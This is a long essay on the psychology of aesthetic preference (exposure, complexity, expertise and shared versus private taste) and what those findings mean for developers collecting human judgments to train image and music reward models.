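The team concluded that "mere exposure to bad art makes people like it less", according to a summary quoted in Improbable Research's *“Mere Exposure to Bad Art” and The Museum of Bad Art* (2013). Kieran told the University of Leeds that people also liked the Millais paintings more after exposure, and took this as a sign that quality matters as well as familiarity.

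Fluency theory can explain the fall if repetition has more than one effect. Reber and colleagues give the example of a blurred picture of a rotting carcass. Each viewing makes the picture easier to see, which is pleasant, but also makes the unpleasant carcass clearer. Repeated viewing could likewise make a painting's faults easier to notice. In earlier experiments with things people disliked from the start, exposure sometimes raised liking and sometimes lowered it.

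Two painters are a narrow basis for a conclusion about quality. Kinkade and Millais also differ in colour, mood and period, and people might tire of intense sweetness in a good painting too. In a blog post, Meskin, Moore and colleagues describe considering Armen Eloyan's deliberately crude paintings as examples of bad art for follow-up experiments. They dropped the paintings after coming to like them, reasoning that bad paintings should have become less likeable. This was before any follow-up experiment, so it doesn't undermine the Kinkade result. But if researchers decide which paintings are bad by whether people come to like them less, they can no longer test whether people come to like bad paintings less.

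### What a judgment made in seconds captures

Quick judgments can be highly repeatable across groups. A year after the first experiment, Cutting showed 25 of the pairs to another class, again for about eight seconds each. The two classes' preference rates correlated at 0.80. A developer who repeated such a collection with similar people would therefore get similar averages, though any one student might not choose the same way twice.

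A single quick judgment can't capture how liking changes with repeated viewing. Two paintings may get the same rating at first sight even if viewers would come to enjoy one and tire of the other. Van den Bergh and Vrana, whose experiment Reber and colleagues describe, found that liking rose over the first nine exposures. After 27 exposures, it had risen if the repetition was inconspicuous and fallen if it was obvious. People who hang a picture on a wall see it many more than 27 times.

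More careful judgment isn't necessarily a better guide to later enjoyment. Wilson and colleagues had some participants explain why they liked a poster before choosing one to take home. These people later enjoyed their posters less than people who had followed their first reaction, possibly because some of what people enjoy is hard to put into words. Annotators who score a picture against written criteria before ranking it, as those for *ImageReward* did, could face a similar problem. Asking people again later would be a more direct way to find out what they enjoy living with.

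### The inverted U and the people behind it

Berlyne proposed that liking rises with complexity and then falls, forming an upside-down U. On this view, a blank wall is dull and a tangle of lines is confusing. Many later researchers found this curve, but others found that liking rose steadily, fell steadily or was lowest at medium complexity.

Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016), in *Liking versus Complexity*, suspected that averaging across people was part of the reason. They generated 144 grey patterns of scattered circles, hexagons, squares or triangles, some with a few large shapes and others with thousands of small ones. Thirty people saw each pattern for one second and rated how much they liked it from 1 to 9, then went through all the patterns again to rate their complexity. The researchers rescaled each person's ratings to the same average and spread to make generous and severe raters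 comparable. Average liking followed an inverted U, rising and then falling as complexity increased.

They then grouped the participants by their liking ratings using k-means clustering, which divides people into a chosen number of groups so that each person's ratings are as close as possible to their group's average. They tried two to eight groups, and two gave the most compact and well-separated clusters. In the larger group, with 20 people, liking fell as complexity rose (r = −0.79). In the other, with 10 people, liking rose with complexity (r = 0.87). Both groups gave much the same complexity ratings, so their difference in liking didn't come from disagreement about what was complex.

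According to the fitted coefficients, liking fell by about 0.29 standard deviations per unit of standardised complexity in the larger group and rose by about 0.43 in the smaller one. Weighted by group size, these slopes average (20 × −0.285 + 10 × 0.434)/30, or about −0.045. The average person therefore seems almost indifferent to complexity, although both groups responded to it strongly.

However, two straight lines always average to another straight line, so opposite preferences can't produce an inverted U unless they bend. Let x run from 0 for the simplest pattern to 1 for the most complex. Suppose people who like simplicity rate a pattern 1 − x², and people who like complexity rate it 1 − (1 − x)². Their liking falls slowly near their favourite and faster further away. With two lovers of simplicity for each lover of complexity, the average is

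(2(1 − x²) + 1 − (1 − x)²) / 3 = (2 + 2x − 3x²) / 3,

which peaks at x = 1/3, where nobody's favourite lies. The medium picture in the invented ratings wins for the same reason, but it would come last if both groups gave it a 4 instead of a 6.

The division into two groups is less certain than the disagreement itself. The sample was small, and k-means would divide people into two groups even if their preferences were spread evenly from a strong love of simplicity to a strong love of complexity. The measure used to choose the number of groups can't assess a single group, so the analysis could not have identified one varied population.

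Güçlütürk and colleagues also report that a model with a separate straight line for each of two groups fits the ratings much better than a single curve. But they had formed the groups from those same ratings, which gives the two-group model an advantage. A fairer test would sort people by their ratings of half the patterns and then predict their ratings of the other half, or compare the two-group model with one that gives each person a separate slope.

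Güçlütürk and van Lier (2019), in *Decomposing Complexity Preferences for Music*, repeated the analysis on existing data from a much larger sample. In that data, 353 online workers had rated 15-second excerpts from 25 songs, in genres from bluegrass to avant-garde classical, and 40 other people had rated the songs' complexity. The workers again separated best into two groups, 190 who preferred more complex songs and 163 who preferred simpler ones.

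Liking rose by about 0.28 standard deviations per unit of complexity in one group and fell by about 0.26 in the other. In the whole sample, the slope was only 0.02 and there was no reliable curve, so this time the average did not form an inverted U. A developer who looked only at the averages might conclude that complexity doesn't matter to listeners. The same caution about clustering applies, although the larger sample makes it less likely that a few unusual people produced the opposing trends.

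Complexity also left much of the disagreement unexplained. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole sample scored 0.10 and the two groups scored 0.20 and 0.24, so members of the same group still differed widely over particular songs. The group that liked simpler music was about six years older on average and included a larger share of women. But a model that used age, gender and two personality measures placed only 64% of people in the right group, compared with 54% for always guessing the larger group.

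Two other experiments suggest that some people do like moderate complexity best. Güçlütürk and van Lier describe work by Spehar and co-authors with images resembling fractals. One group preferred more of the property being varied, another preferred less, a third preferred a middle level and a fourth showed no clear preference. Benson, Kathios and Loui (2024), in *Predictive coding in musical anhedonia*, played 15 drum patterns to 287 people. They compared 13 people who get unusually little pleasure from music with 13 similar people who enjoy it normally. In both groups, ratings of pleasure formed an inverted U, with the peak at moderate complexity.

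In the drum experiment, Benson and colleagues grouped people by how rewarding they find music, not by the complexity they prefer, so each group of 13 could still contain people with opposite preferences. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the idea that averages hide opposing tastes. The inverted U is best treated as describing some averages, and it may not describe the individuals included in them.

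### Typicality against novelty

In 2003, Paul Hekkert, Dirk Snelders and Piet van Wieringen used ratings of consumer products to study why people seek out new things if they also like what is easy and familiar. They found that typicality and novelty each made a product more attractive, but worked against each other because a novel product is rarely typical. The most attractive products were as novel as they could be while remaining good examples of their kind.

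Simple correlations can hide effects like these. Suppose that liking rises by 0.5 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in typicality or novelty, holding the other constant, and that typicality and novelty correlate at −0.8. The correlation between typicality and liking is then only 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = 0.1, because more typical products tend to be less novel. The correlation between novelty and liking is also 0.1. Someone who checked each quality separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered much.

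The balance between familiarity and novelty also depends on what a picture shows. In *Familiarity and Novelty in Aesthetic Preference*, Song, Kwak and Kim (2021) showed 21 people without art training the same painting over 15 trials, each time beside a new one, and asked which they preferred and how strongly. Participants preferred the familiar painting when both were simple portraits, but the new one when both were complex landscapes or when both were abstract, whether simple or complex.

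Eye tracking, however, showed that participants generally looked more often at the new painting in all six combinations of subject and complexity, even among the simple portraits, where they liked the familiar one better. People can therefore look more often at a picture they like less. The experiment was small, and its repetition was obvious, which is when fluency theory predicts that people will discount familiarity. Cutting's classroom exposures were spread over weeks and easy to forget, which may be why they were more effective.

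### Quick pleasure and slower interest

Graf and Landwehr (2017), in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, point out that many researchers have linked liking to ease of processing, while others have linked it to difficulty. Their 2015 pleasure-interest model accounts for both with two stages. People first process an object automatically, and ease at this stage gives them pleasure. If they are motivated enough to continue, they process it more deliberately, and an object that was hard at first can become interesting as they make sense of it. If they can't make sense of it, they are left confused.

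According to Güçlütürk and colleagues, this implies that a viewer who stops after the automatic stage should like things less as they get more complex. If the viewer makes the effort to go further, liking may follow an inverted U, rising with complexity and then falling once objects become too complex to make sense of.

Their own results fit this only loosely. People who liked complex patterns took about 1.8 seconds to rate their liking, compared with 1.6 seconds for people who liked simple ones. The two groups rated complexity about equally fast. The extra time might reflect deliberate processing, but the researchers noticed the difference only after forming the groups, and they didn't measure anyone's motivation. In the group that liked complexity, liking also kept rising up to the most complex patterns, so the model fits only if none of the patterns was complex enough to confuse those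 viewers.

The model nevertheless implies that a single overall rating can hide a difference between two pictures, because one that is pleasant at once can get the same score as one that rewards a longer look. An annotator who works quickly through many comparisons has little reason to look longer, so the answers probably favour pictures that are pleasant at once. Asking separately which picture is more pleasant and which is more interesting would at least record the difference, though it would not make a hurried annotator look longer.

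### What each problem calls for

Reweighting can't remove a bias that all annotators share, so developers who want to correct for a general preference for what is easy to process have to change how they collect judgments. Even a small bias can greatly change what a model produces. Suppose the win rates from Cutting's two classes, 57% and 48%, applied to a single pair of outputs that the starting model was equally likely to produce. At β = 0.1, RLHF would move the model toward producing the more frequently reproduced picture 94% of the time with the first class's votes, but only 31% of the time with the second's.

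Developers could show pictures for longer, ask the same people again after a few weeks, or control how often annotators have already seen each style. Longer viewing is the easiest option, and the experiment with circles suggests that ten seconds can be enough to remove the advantage of high contrast. Longer viewing is less likely to remove the appeal of typical pictures, because they remain typical however long people look at them.

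None of these changes would make people agree about complexity. Longer viewing might lead some people to enjoy more complex pictures, as the pleasure-interest model predicts, but others would still prefer simple ones. To serve both groups, a developer has to record who made which choices and learn more than one score for each output. Age and gender are poor substitutes for that record, judging by how badly they predicted listeners' groups in the music data.

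A preference for things that are easy to process can also divide people, because what is easy depends on what they have seen and heard before. Reber and colleagues use this to explain why infants differ little in their responses to music while adults differ a great deal. In their account, people grow up with the music of their own culture and social class, and it becomes easier for them to process. If most annotators come from one country, their shared preference for its familiar styles will look like a general human preference in the data. Users who grew up with other styles don't share that preference, so in this case recruiting annotators from other backgrounds does help.

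## Trained and untrained judges compared

People who train in an art see or hear far more of it than others, which should change what they find easy to take in and what they like. In experiments, trained people tend to judge complex chords, abstract paintings and asymmetrical patterns more favorably than untrained people do. Many of the differences are small, though, and some would not change which of two pictures a person chose.

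### Chords

In *Aesthetic preference and syntactic prototypicality in music*, Smith and Melara (1990) tested the theory that listeners most enjoy music that departs somewhat from what they expect. Experts and novices judged chord progressions at seven levels of typicality. Even the novices were very sensitive to departures from the usual rules of harmony, and everyone found atypical progressions more interesting and complex. But novices and undergraduate music students preferred the typical progressions, and only graduate music students preferred the atypical ones.

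A developer who asked listeners which progression was more interesting would therefore get much the same answer from everyone, but if the developer asked which one they preferred, the graduate students would be in the minority. The undergraduates shared the novices' preferences despite their formal training, so an experiment that uses undergraduates as its experts can miss a change in taste that comes later.

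Other researchers have also found considerable musical ability in untrained listeners. Bigand and Poulin-Charronnat (2006), in *Are we experienced listeners?*, review abilities that don't depend on formal training. Dolan (2026), in *You might understand music theory better than you think*, describes recent evidence that musicians and non-musicians use harmonic context in very similar ways to predict and remember music.

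*Musicians and non-musicians show different preference profiles for single chords* (Witek, Matthews and colleagues, 2023) compared 25 practising musicians who had trained for more than eight years with 24 people who had trained for less than one. Participants rated 20 piano chords from 1 to 5. The chords had four levels of complexity: bare octaves, plain major triads, major chords with added notes, and chords with a harsh interval called a flat ninth. Before each trial, they heard a jumble of notes so that they would not hear one chord as leading to the next.

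| Chords | Musicians' liking minus non-musicians' liking |
|---|---|
| Octaves | −0.76 |
| Triads (low complexity) | −0.15 (not reliable) |
| Added notes (medium) | +0.47 |
| Flat ninths (high) | +0.48 |

Liking followed an inverted U in both groups, and both liked the harshest chords about one point less than the medium ones. Non-musicians liked triads 0.41 points more than medium chords, while musicians liked medium chords 0.21 points more than triads, a difference that could be due to chance.

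Suppose these estimates held in a larger pool with a share m of musicians. The triads' lead in the average rating would be 0.41 × (1 − m) − 0.21 × m, which reaches zero at m = 0.66. The medium chords would have the higher average only if more than about two-thirds of the annotators were musicians of this kind.

Of the earlier experiments on chords that Witek and colleagues cite, one found no effect of training and two found that musicians disliked dissonance more than non-musicians did. Witek and colleagues suspect that the effect of training depends on the music, how complexity is measured and how "musician" is defined.

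### Paintings, patterns and colour

In *The Impact of Level of Expertise on the Evaluation*, Hekkert and van Wieringen (1996) made figurative and abstract versions of 12 post-impressionist paintings, each in colour and in black and white, for a total of 48 pictures. Three groups of 20 people, with different levels of expertise in art, rated them. People liked the paintings less without colour or a recognisable subject, but the drop was smaller for people with more expertise.

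Van Paasschen, Bacci and Melcher (2015), in *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, used 100 abstract works and 50 portraits from an exhibition in northern Italy. Their 20 experts were artists, art teachers, art students and museum workers, and their 40 novices had no particular background in art. In the first session, participants saw half of the works on a screen for two seconds each and rated them from 1 to 7. Experts gave higher average ratings than novices for beauty (4.3 against 3.8) and for how much they would like the work in their home (4.1 against 3.6). Both gaps were a little over half a standard deviation. The groups did not differ reliably in how happy or how excited the works made them feel.

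Most preference data would not show this kind of difference. The experts gave higher ratings to both portraits and abstract works, and a viewer who adds half a point to every picture still makes the same choice in every pair. The post-impressionist paintings are more relevant to a pooled reward, because expertise changed how differently people rated two versions of the same painting.

Half of the novices watched a 30-minute video on the relevant styles and their history before a second session in the museum. Afterwards, their ratings of beauty and liking were between those of the other novices and the experts, and did not differ reliably from either. Their liking did not fall in the museum, while the other groups' liking did. Van Paasschen and colleagues could not tell whether the information had helped or whether the viewers had felt special after receiving it. In either case, a developer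 can't expect a short briefing to turn lay annotators into experts.

Symmetry is a good test of how training affects taste because almost everyone finds symmetrical patterns easier to process. In *Symmetry Is Not a Universal Law of Beauty*, Leder and co-authors (2019) asked artists, art historians and non-experts to rate the beauty of patterns that varied in symmetry and complexity. The artists and art historians found simple, asymmetrical patterns the most beautiful, the opposite of what non-experts typically prefer.

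Weichselbaum, Leder and Ansorge (2018), in *Implicit and Explicit Evaluation of Visual Symmetry*, found a milder effect among students of art history and psychology. Students who knew more about art rated asymmetrical patterns as more beautiful than other students did, but still preferred symmetrical ones. Expertise made no difference to the results of an implicit association test, which measures preferences by how quickly people sort things into categories.

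In *What Experts Appreciate in Patterns*, Gartus and co-authors (2020) showed 90 patterns of black triangles to 85 people, 32 of them students or graduates of art history. Lay raters rated asymmetrical patterns lower than every other type. The art history group rated them at least as high as the other types, and liked face-like patterns less than lay raters did.

Trained people were more favourable to asymmetry in all three experiments, but the effect on a pooled reward depends on whether their preference for symmetry is weaker or reversed. Students who only slightly prefer symmetry will still usually choose the symmetrical pattern, so adding them to the pool narrows the gap between the scores without changing their order. Adding people like Leder's artists, who preferred asymmetry, could change the order.

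Reymond, Pelowski and colleagues (2020), in *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images*, took 16 impressionist and expressionist paintings with muted colours and made a second version of each with 50% to 80% more saturation. Seventy-two psychology students liked the more saturated versions better, giving them an average of 49.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, against 46.5 for the originals. For 75 students of art history and design, the averages were 49.2 and 49.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These students also found the altered paintings more confusing, perhaps because the colours didn't fit the style.

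### Wine without the label

*Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analysed 6,175 ratings from 17 blind tastings in the United States. The 506 volunteers tasted 523 wines priced from $1.65 to $150 a bottle. Neither they nor the people serving them knew anything about a wine except its colour. Tasters rated each wine bad, okay, good or great, which the researchers coded from 1 to 4. About 12% of the tasters had some training, such as a sommelier course.

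Untrained tasters liked expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones. Their ratings fell by 0.048 for each unit of the natural logarithm of price, while trained tasters' ratings rose by about 0.09. On a 100-point scale, a wine that costs ten times as much would score about four points lower with untrained tasters and about seven points higher with trained ones. The trained tasters' rise could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.095), but the difference between the groups is better established (p = 0.015). If everyone rated the same wines and about 35% of the tasters had training, the average rating would not change with price.

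However, price and training together explained only about 0.5% of the variation in ratings. Allowing for how generous each taster was overall raised the figure to 18%. Two trained tasters' ratings of a wine can therefore differ far more than the average ratings of the trained and untrained groups.

Goldstein and colleagues also describe tests by Roman Weil, who gave people three glasses, two of which held the same wine, and asked them to find the odd one out. People distinguished a celebrated vintage from a poor one 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Those who could tell the vintages apart were about as likely to prefer the poor one as the celebrated one. The ability to notice a difference is therefore separate from a preference for the version critics recommend, which may not be an ability at all.

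### How training could change taste

One explanation, from fluency theory, is that people who know an art may find its difficult works easier to process than others do, and therefore more pleasant. Witek and colleagues suggest that musicians can fit a complex chord into a musical context they know, while other listeners hear only roughness.

This explains why trained people like complex works more, but not why they would like simple ones less. Yet musicians rated the bare octaves 0.76 points lower than non-musicians did. Years of exposure may have made the simplest sounds dull to them, but we can't tell from the ratings, because people tend to rate things relative to the rest of the set. A musician who keeps the top of the scale for rich chords may give octaves a lower rating than a non-musician does while enjoying them just as much.

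Training may also change the question people think they are answering. Haertel and Carbon (2014), in *Is this a “Fettecke” or just a “greasy corner”?*, showed 17 students without art training 213 photographs of puzzling objects. Of these, 134 were contemporary artworks, such as Salvador Dalí's lobster telephone, and 79 were not. The students rated each object from 1 to 7 for preference, originality, ambiguity, how well they understood it, and artistic quality.

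Lay raters' scores for artistic quality correlated much more strongly with originality (r = 0.87) and ambiguity (r = 0.87) than with preference (r = 0.51). The better they understood an object, the lower they tended to rate its quality (r = −0.48). They can evidently think something is good art without liking it much. An annotator asked to score "quality" may therefore be guessing what the art world admires.

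Haertel and Carbon then showed 80 of the pictures to 20 art students in Cardiff. The art students' quality ratings were more closely tied to preference (r = 0.68) and slightly less closely tied to originality (r = 0.78) than those of the untrained students. In a model that included all the ratings, preference had a weight of 0.40 for the art students and 0.13 for the untrained students. Haertel and Carbon suggest that trained people trust their own reactions more. Their liking may already reflect what they have learned about quality.

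Hekkert and Van Wieringen (1996), in *Beauty in the Eye of Expert and Nonexpert Beholders*, found almost the opposite for originality. They showed slides of work by young artists to professional art experts and to non-experts with an active interest in art. Quality and originality correlated at 0.88 for the experts but only 0.40 for the non-experts. The choice of objects may explain the conflict. Haertel and Carbon mixed art with objects that weren't art, so originality helped to distinguish the two, while the older experiment used only slides of art.

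Raters can also differ in perception as well as preference. Bimler, Snellock and Paramei (2019) point out that observers often disagree about how complex an artwork is or how similar two artworks are. Training could change these perceptions without changing a person's ideal level of complexity.

Finally, training may not be the cause of these differences. Goldstein and colleagues ask whether trained tasters acquired their taste or took up training because they already tasted wine differently. In the chord experiment, musicians who scored higher for openness to experience and for seeking out music in daily life had a stronger preference for medium chords over triads. The correlation with the amount of training was weaker and fell just short of significance. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to years of training, and the only random assignment, to a half-hour video, had little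 effect.

### Hume's critics and Bourdieu's classes

If trained people have different tastes, a developer must decide whether their votes should count for more. The philosopher David Hume gave the classic argument for listening to them in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a cask of wine. One notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and others laugh at them until someone empties the cask and finds a key on a leather thong.

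Hume concluded that some people perceive qualities that others miss. He thought good critics combine this delicacy with good sense, practice, experience in comparing works and freedom from prejudice, and that their joint verdict is the true standard of taste. But he also allowed for differences that nobody can correct, such as when a man's favorite author is Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty.

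In the story, the key in the cask proves that the men tasted something real, but not that a hint of leather makes wine worse. Likewise, telling two vintages apart did not lead Weil's tasters to prefer the famous one.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu doubted that trained taste is better taste. In *Distinction* (1979), he drew on surveys of 1,217 people in France in the 1960s. University teachers were much more likely than manual workers to choose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* as a favourite, while manual workers more often chose *The Blue Danube*. People with more schooling were also more likely to say that cabbages could make a beautiful photograph. Bourdieu argued that people acquire such tastes through their upbringing and education, and that these tastes set them apart from the classes below. If he was right, giving experts extra votes in the name of quality would favour one class.

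Some experiments support part of this argument. *Social reputation influences on liking and willingness-to-pay for artworks* reviews several of them. People liked paintings more when they believed the paintings came from a prestigious museum rather than a computer, and their liking also shifted when they learned what experts or their peers thought. A researcher told PsyPost about an experiment in which art experts relied on prestige. Laypeople preferred artworks with more attractive faces, while the experts preferred those with less attractive ones. The researcher suspected that the art world may be deliberately moving away from innate preferences, but cautioned that the link with prestige needed much more research.

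Prestige can't explain every difference between trained and untrained judges, however, because Goldstein's trained tasters could not see a label or a price, and the triangle patterns had no famous maker. The art historians who rated those patterns might still have been applying a lesson from their training, that symmetry is too easy. Bourdieu would call that a mark of class and Hume might call it practice, and ratings alone aren't enough to tell which is right.

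Formal training is also a poor measure of what Bourdieu had in mind. Lidegaard et al. cite research on art professionals and other cultivated people in which familiarity with art, not degrees or diplomas, mattered for experiencing it intensely. A developer who recruits experts by their qualifications could exclude some of the most practised viewers.

### Consistency and agreement

Hume's argument requires practised judges to give consistent verdicts, and wine judges often don't. In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008), Robert Hodgson reported four years of tests at a California competition. Panels of four expert judges received 30 wines at a time, including three glasses poured from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges kept their scores for the identical glasses within a single medal category. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything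 from a bronze to a gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked.

The paintings with stronger colours seem to provide similar evidence about art. Reymond and colleagues showed each picture for a tenth of a second and later for as long as the viewer wanted. Liking at the two times correlated at about 0.7 for the art students and 0.83 for the psychology students. But the researchers correlated each person's average rating across the pictures, so the figures measure whether people who gave high ratings the first time also did so the second time, not whether they ranked the pictures in the same order. The art students also looked for longer, with a median of 62 seconds per picture against 45 for the psychology students, and may have had good reason to change their minds.

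A judge can also be self-consistent without agreeing with other judges. Hekkert and Van Wieringen calculated agreement within each group for the slides of young artists' work, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Quality rated | Agreement among experts | Agreement among non-experts | Did the two groups agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.17 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Craftsmanship | 0.21 | 0.08 | No |
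| Overall quality | 0.22 | 0.16 | No |

The professionals agreed with one another much more than the non-experts did about craftsmanship, but only slightly more about overall quality and slightly less about originality. If r is the reliability of a single judge, the average of n judges has a reliability of

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

For overall quality, five experts with r = 0.22 would reach a reliability of 0.59, and seven or eight non-experts with r = 0.16 would match that. A developer who only wants a stable average can therefore hire a few more lay raters. But the two groups did not agree about quality, so the lay average would differ from the experts' verdict no matter how many lay raters were added.

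Discussion doesn't solve the problem of disagreement among experts. In *Assessment of aesthetic quality of artworks by expert observers*, Hekkert and van Wieringen (1997) compared the average of four to six experts' separate scores with the verdict the same experts reached after discussion. The group's verdict often reflected one member's original opinion. Hekkert and van Wieringen concluded that committees awarding grants to young artists should average independent judgments. Averaging can hide divisions among the public, but it prevents one persuasive expert from determining the group's verdict.

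### Order, money and other distractions

A judge can be consistent and still respond to something other than quality. Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours showed this in *Expert Opinion and Compensation* (2003), using the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Brussels. The organisers draw lots for the order in which the finalists play, so order should be unrelated to talent. Yet the jury tended to rank pianists lower if they played early.

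*Expert Judgment versus Public Opinion* (2005), by Marco Haan and co-authors, compares the national contests in which countries choose their songs for Eurovision. Some countries used expert juries and others used telephone votes by viewers. A song's place in the running order affected the results under both methods, but less so with juries. Haan and co-authors concluded that experts are better, though imperfect, judges of quality.

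Their conclusion goes further than the test supports. A jury that always chose the shortest song would be unaffected by running order, but it would not be a good judge of songs. The result does show that running order biased the experts' votes less, which is a reason to trust them more where that bias is likely. Developers can also remove the bias by showing annotators the outputs in random order.

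Experts also seem to resist the influence of money. In earlier experiments, people valued paintings more highly when they were shown beside the logo of a company that had sponsored the experiment. Kirk and co-authors repeated the procedure with art experts and found no such bias (*Domain expertise insulates against judgment bias by monetary favors*, 2011). Together with the evidence on prestige, this suggests that training protects people from some outside influences and may expose them to others.

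### What would make a judge right

To call experts right, rather than just different or consistent, researchers need an answer that doesn't come from the experts. Francuz, Zaniewski and colleagues (2018) tried to provide one in *Eye Movement Correlates of Expertise in Visual Arts*. They chose 25 paintings whose composition they considered almost perfectly balanced, and an artist made three altered versions of each, with slight, moderate and significant damage to the balance. The researchers asked 23 students of art or art history and 19 other students which version in a pair was more pleasant to look at, and counted the original as the correct answer.

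The art students chose the original more often as the damage increased, even when the painting was little known, so they weren't just recognising famous works. The other students chose it no more often when the damage was severe. But some trained students preferred altered versions and some untrained students preferred the originals, so the skill only partly coincided with training.

The answer counted as correct was still one artist's opinion. Iwo Zaniewski, a co-author, made all the altered versions and had painted nine of the 25 originals. The art students were skilled at detecting changes that Zaniewski considered harmful, but a viewer who found an altered version more pleasant was not wrong about their own pleasure.

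Price and later success are not independent of expert judgment either. Goldstein and colleagues cite evidence that the critic Robert Parker's ratings raise the price of Bordeaux, so trained tasters who like expensive wine may partly be agreeing with other experts. Ginsburgh and van Ours found that a high rank in the piano competition helped a pianist's career even when it came from a lucky place in the playing order. A jury can therefore appear to have predicted success that its own ranking helped cause.

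Critics and large audiences both judge films, but neither group's judgments are a neutral standard for assessing the other's. In *Popular Appeal versus Expert Judgments of Motion Pictures* (1999), the marketing researcher Morris Holbrook found that films critics admired tended to be slightly more popular with ordinary viewers, although the two groups valued different features. A developer who wants to predict what most viewers will enjoy has little reason to give critics' judgments extra weight. People who have seen a lot of film noir, however, can better judge whether a film is a good example of the genre.

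The case for extra weight is therefore strongest when judges are asked about craft or how good a work is of its kind, and weakest when they are asked what they like. Even where extra weight is justified, it works badly within a single pooled reward. Suppose 5% of annotators are experts who all choose B, and everyone else chooses A. If each expert's vote counts ten times, B still gets only 34% of the total. With β = 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to produce either output, RLHF would move the model towards producing B about once in 600 outputs. If each expert's vote counts 30 times, B gets 61% of the total and about 99% of the outputs, so the other 95% of annotators almost never see what they prefer.

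## How far taste is shared, within and across cultures

A developer could tell a wavering crowd from a divided one by asking each person to choose between the same two pictures twice. If everyone wavers, with a 70% chance of choosing the left picture each time, only 58% of people would give the same answer twice, whereas everyone would in a divided crowd, where each person has a fixed preference. Psychologists similarly use repeated ratings to separate stable taste from noise, then measure how much of that stable taste people share.

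### Why each person has to rate twice

Suppose a painting averages 4 out of 7, and a viewer who usually rates no higher than others gives it a 6. The extra two points could reflect the viewer's own taste or a passing mood. A second rating a week later helps separate the two, because the taste should last that long and the mood probably won't.

In 2006, the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp used repeated ratings of faces to divide variance, a measure of how widely ratings spread, into several parts. The variance between the faces' average ratings reflects shared taste, V_shared. The variance in how particular people respond to particular faces, beyond those averages, reflects private taste, V_private, if it persists across sessions. Some people also give higher ratings to every face, which adds V_judge, and the remaining variance is mostly noise.

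Hönekopp's beholder index is the private share of stable taste. It has two versions, because a generous rater may really enjoy everything more or may just use the scale differently:

b₁ = V_private / (V_private + V_shared)

b₂ = (V_private + V_judge) / (V_private + V_judge + V_shared).

For a reward model trained on comparisons, b₁ is the relevant version, because generosity doesn't affect which of two pictures a person chooses.

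*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to 95 young women in Vienna, none of them art experts. Each woman rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces, then rated them again a week later. For the women who followed their own taste, the variance in ratings divided as follows:

| Source of variance | Abstract artworks | Faces |
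|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Private taste | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Generosity of the rater | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Differences between sessions | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |

The beholder index b₁ was 0.74 for the artworks and 0.36 for the faces. Counting raters' generosity as part of their taste raised the figures to 0.79 and 0.44.

Leder and colleagues told the other half of the women to ignore their own taste and rate as people in general would. For faces, the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98, so the instruction barely changed which faces were rated highest. For abstract art, the correlation was only 0.64. Annotators who try to judge for the public could therefore rank abstract pictures quite differently from annotators who report their own liking.

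The index also depends on the choice of objects. If all the pictures are about equally good, there is little shared variance, and private taste looks more important. Leder and colleagues used preliminary ratings to choose sets with a wide range of appeal. Developers often compare several outputs for the same prompt. These may differ less in quality than a varied set of paintings does, so private taste could matter more in developers' data.

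People also agreed less about art than about faces in other experiments. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared several kinds of picture. Starr, one of the team, later put the shared part of stable taste at 66% for faces, 29% for natural landscapes, 12% for interiors, 11% for the outsides of buildings and 8% for artworks (*Aesthetic experience models human learning*, 2023). People repeated their own ratings about equally well for every kind of picture, so noise doesn't explain the low agreement about art.

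The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018) suggested why people agree more about faces and landscapes than about artworks and buildings. People from many backgrounds like landscapes with open views and water, but the features of artworks and buildings may have no such clear relevance to most people's lives. Voices complicate this explanation. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, listeners judged 22 classical singers who sang melodies as lullabies, pop songs and opera arias, and also read the words aloud. The listeners' tastes differed greatly, even for speaking voices, which are as natural as faces.

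### Reliable averages from people who disagree

An average can be almost perfectly repeatable even if the people whose ratings it combines agree only moderately. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* (Brielmann and Pelli, 2019), 757 online workers in the United States each rated the beauty of 225 everyday photographs from a set of 900. When the researchers repeatedly split the raters into random halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.976. The ratings of any two people correlated at only about 0.40.

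The Spearman-Brown formula, which gives the reliability of a panel of art experts, explains the difference. If two people's ratings typically correlate at r = 0.4, the average of 60 people has a reliability of (60 × 0.4) / (1 + 59 × 0.4), or 0.976. Each half in the experiment had between 52 and 184 raters per photograph, for which the formula gives 0.97 to 0.99. Averaging removes private taste along with noise, because one person's fondness for a photograph tends to cancel another's dislike.

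Researchers often report a high Cronbach's alpha as evidence that raters agree. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, object that alpha rises with the number of raters even if their agreement stays the same. In the Vienna experiment, alpha was 0.92 for the abstract artworks, although any two women's ratings correlated at only about 0.2 on average. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same 0.92 for that correlation and 47 or 48 raters, the number of women in each group.

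A developer who wants to predict what one more person will like soon stops gaining from extra raters. The average of n people's ratings should correlate with that person's ratings at

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1) × r),

which levels off at √r. For r = 0.4, the limit is 0.63.

| Number of raters | Reliability of their average | Correlation with another person's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
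| 60 | 0.976 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.63 |

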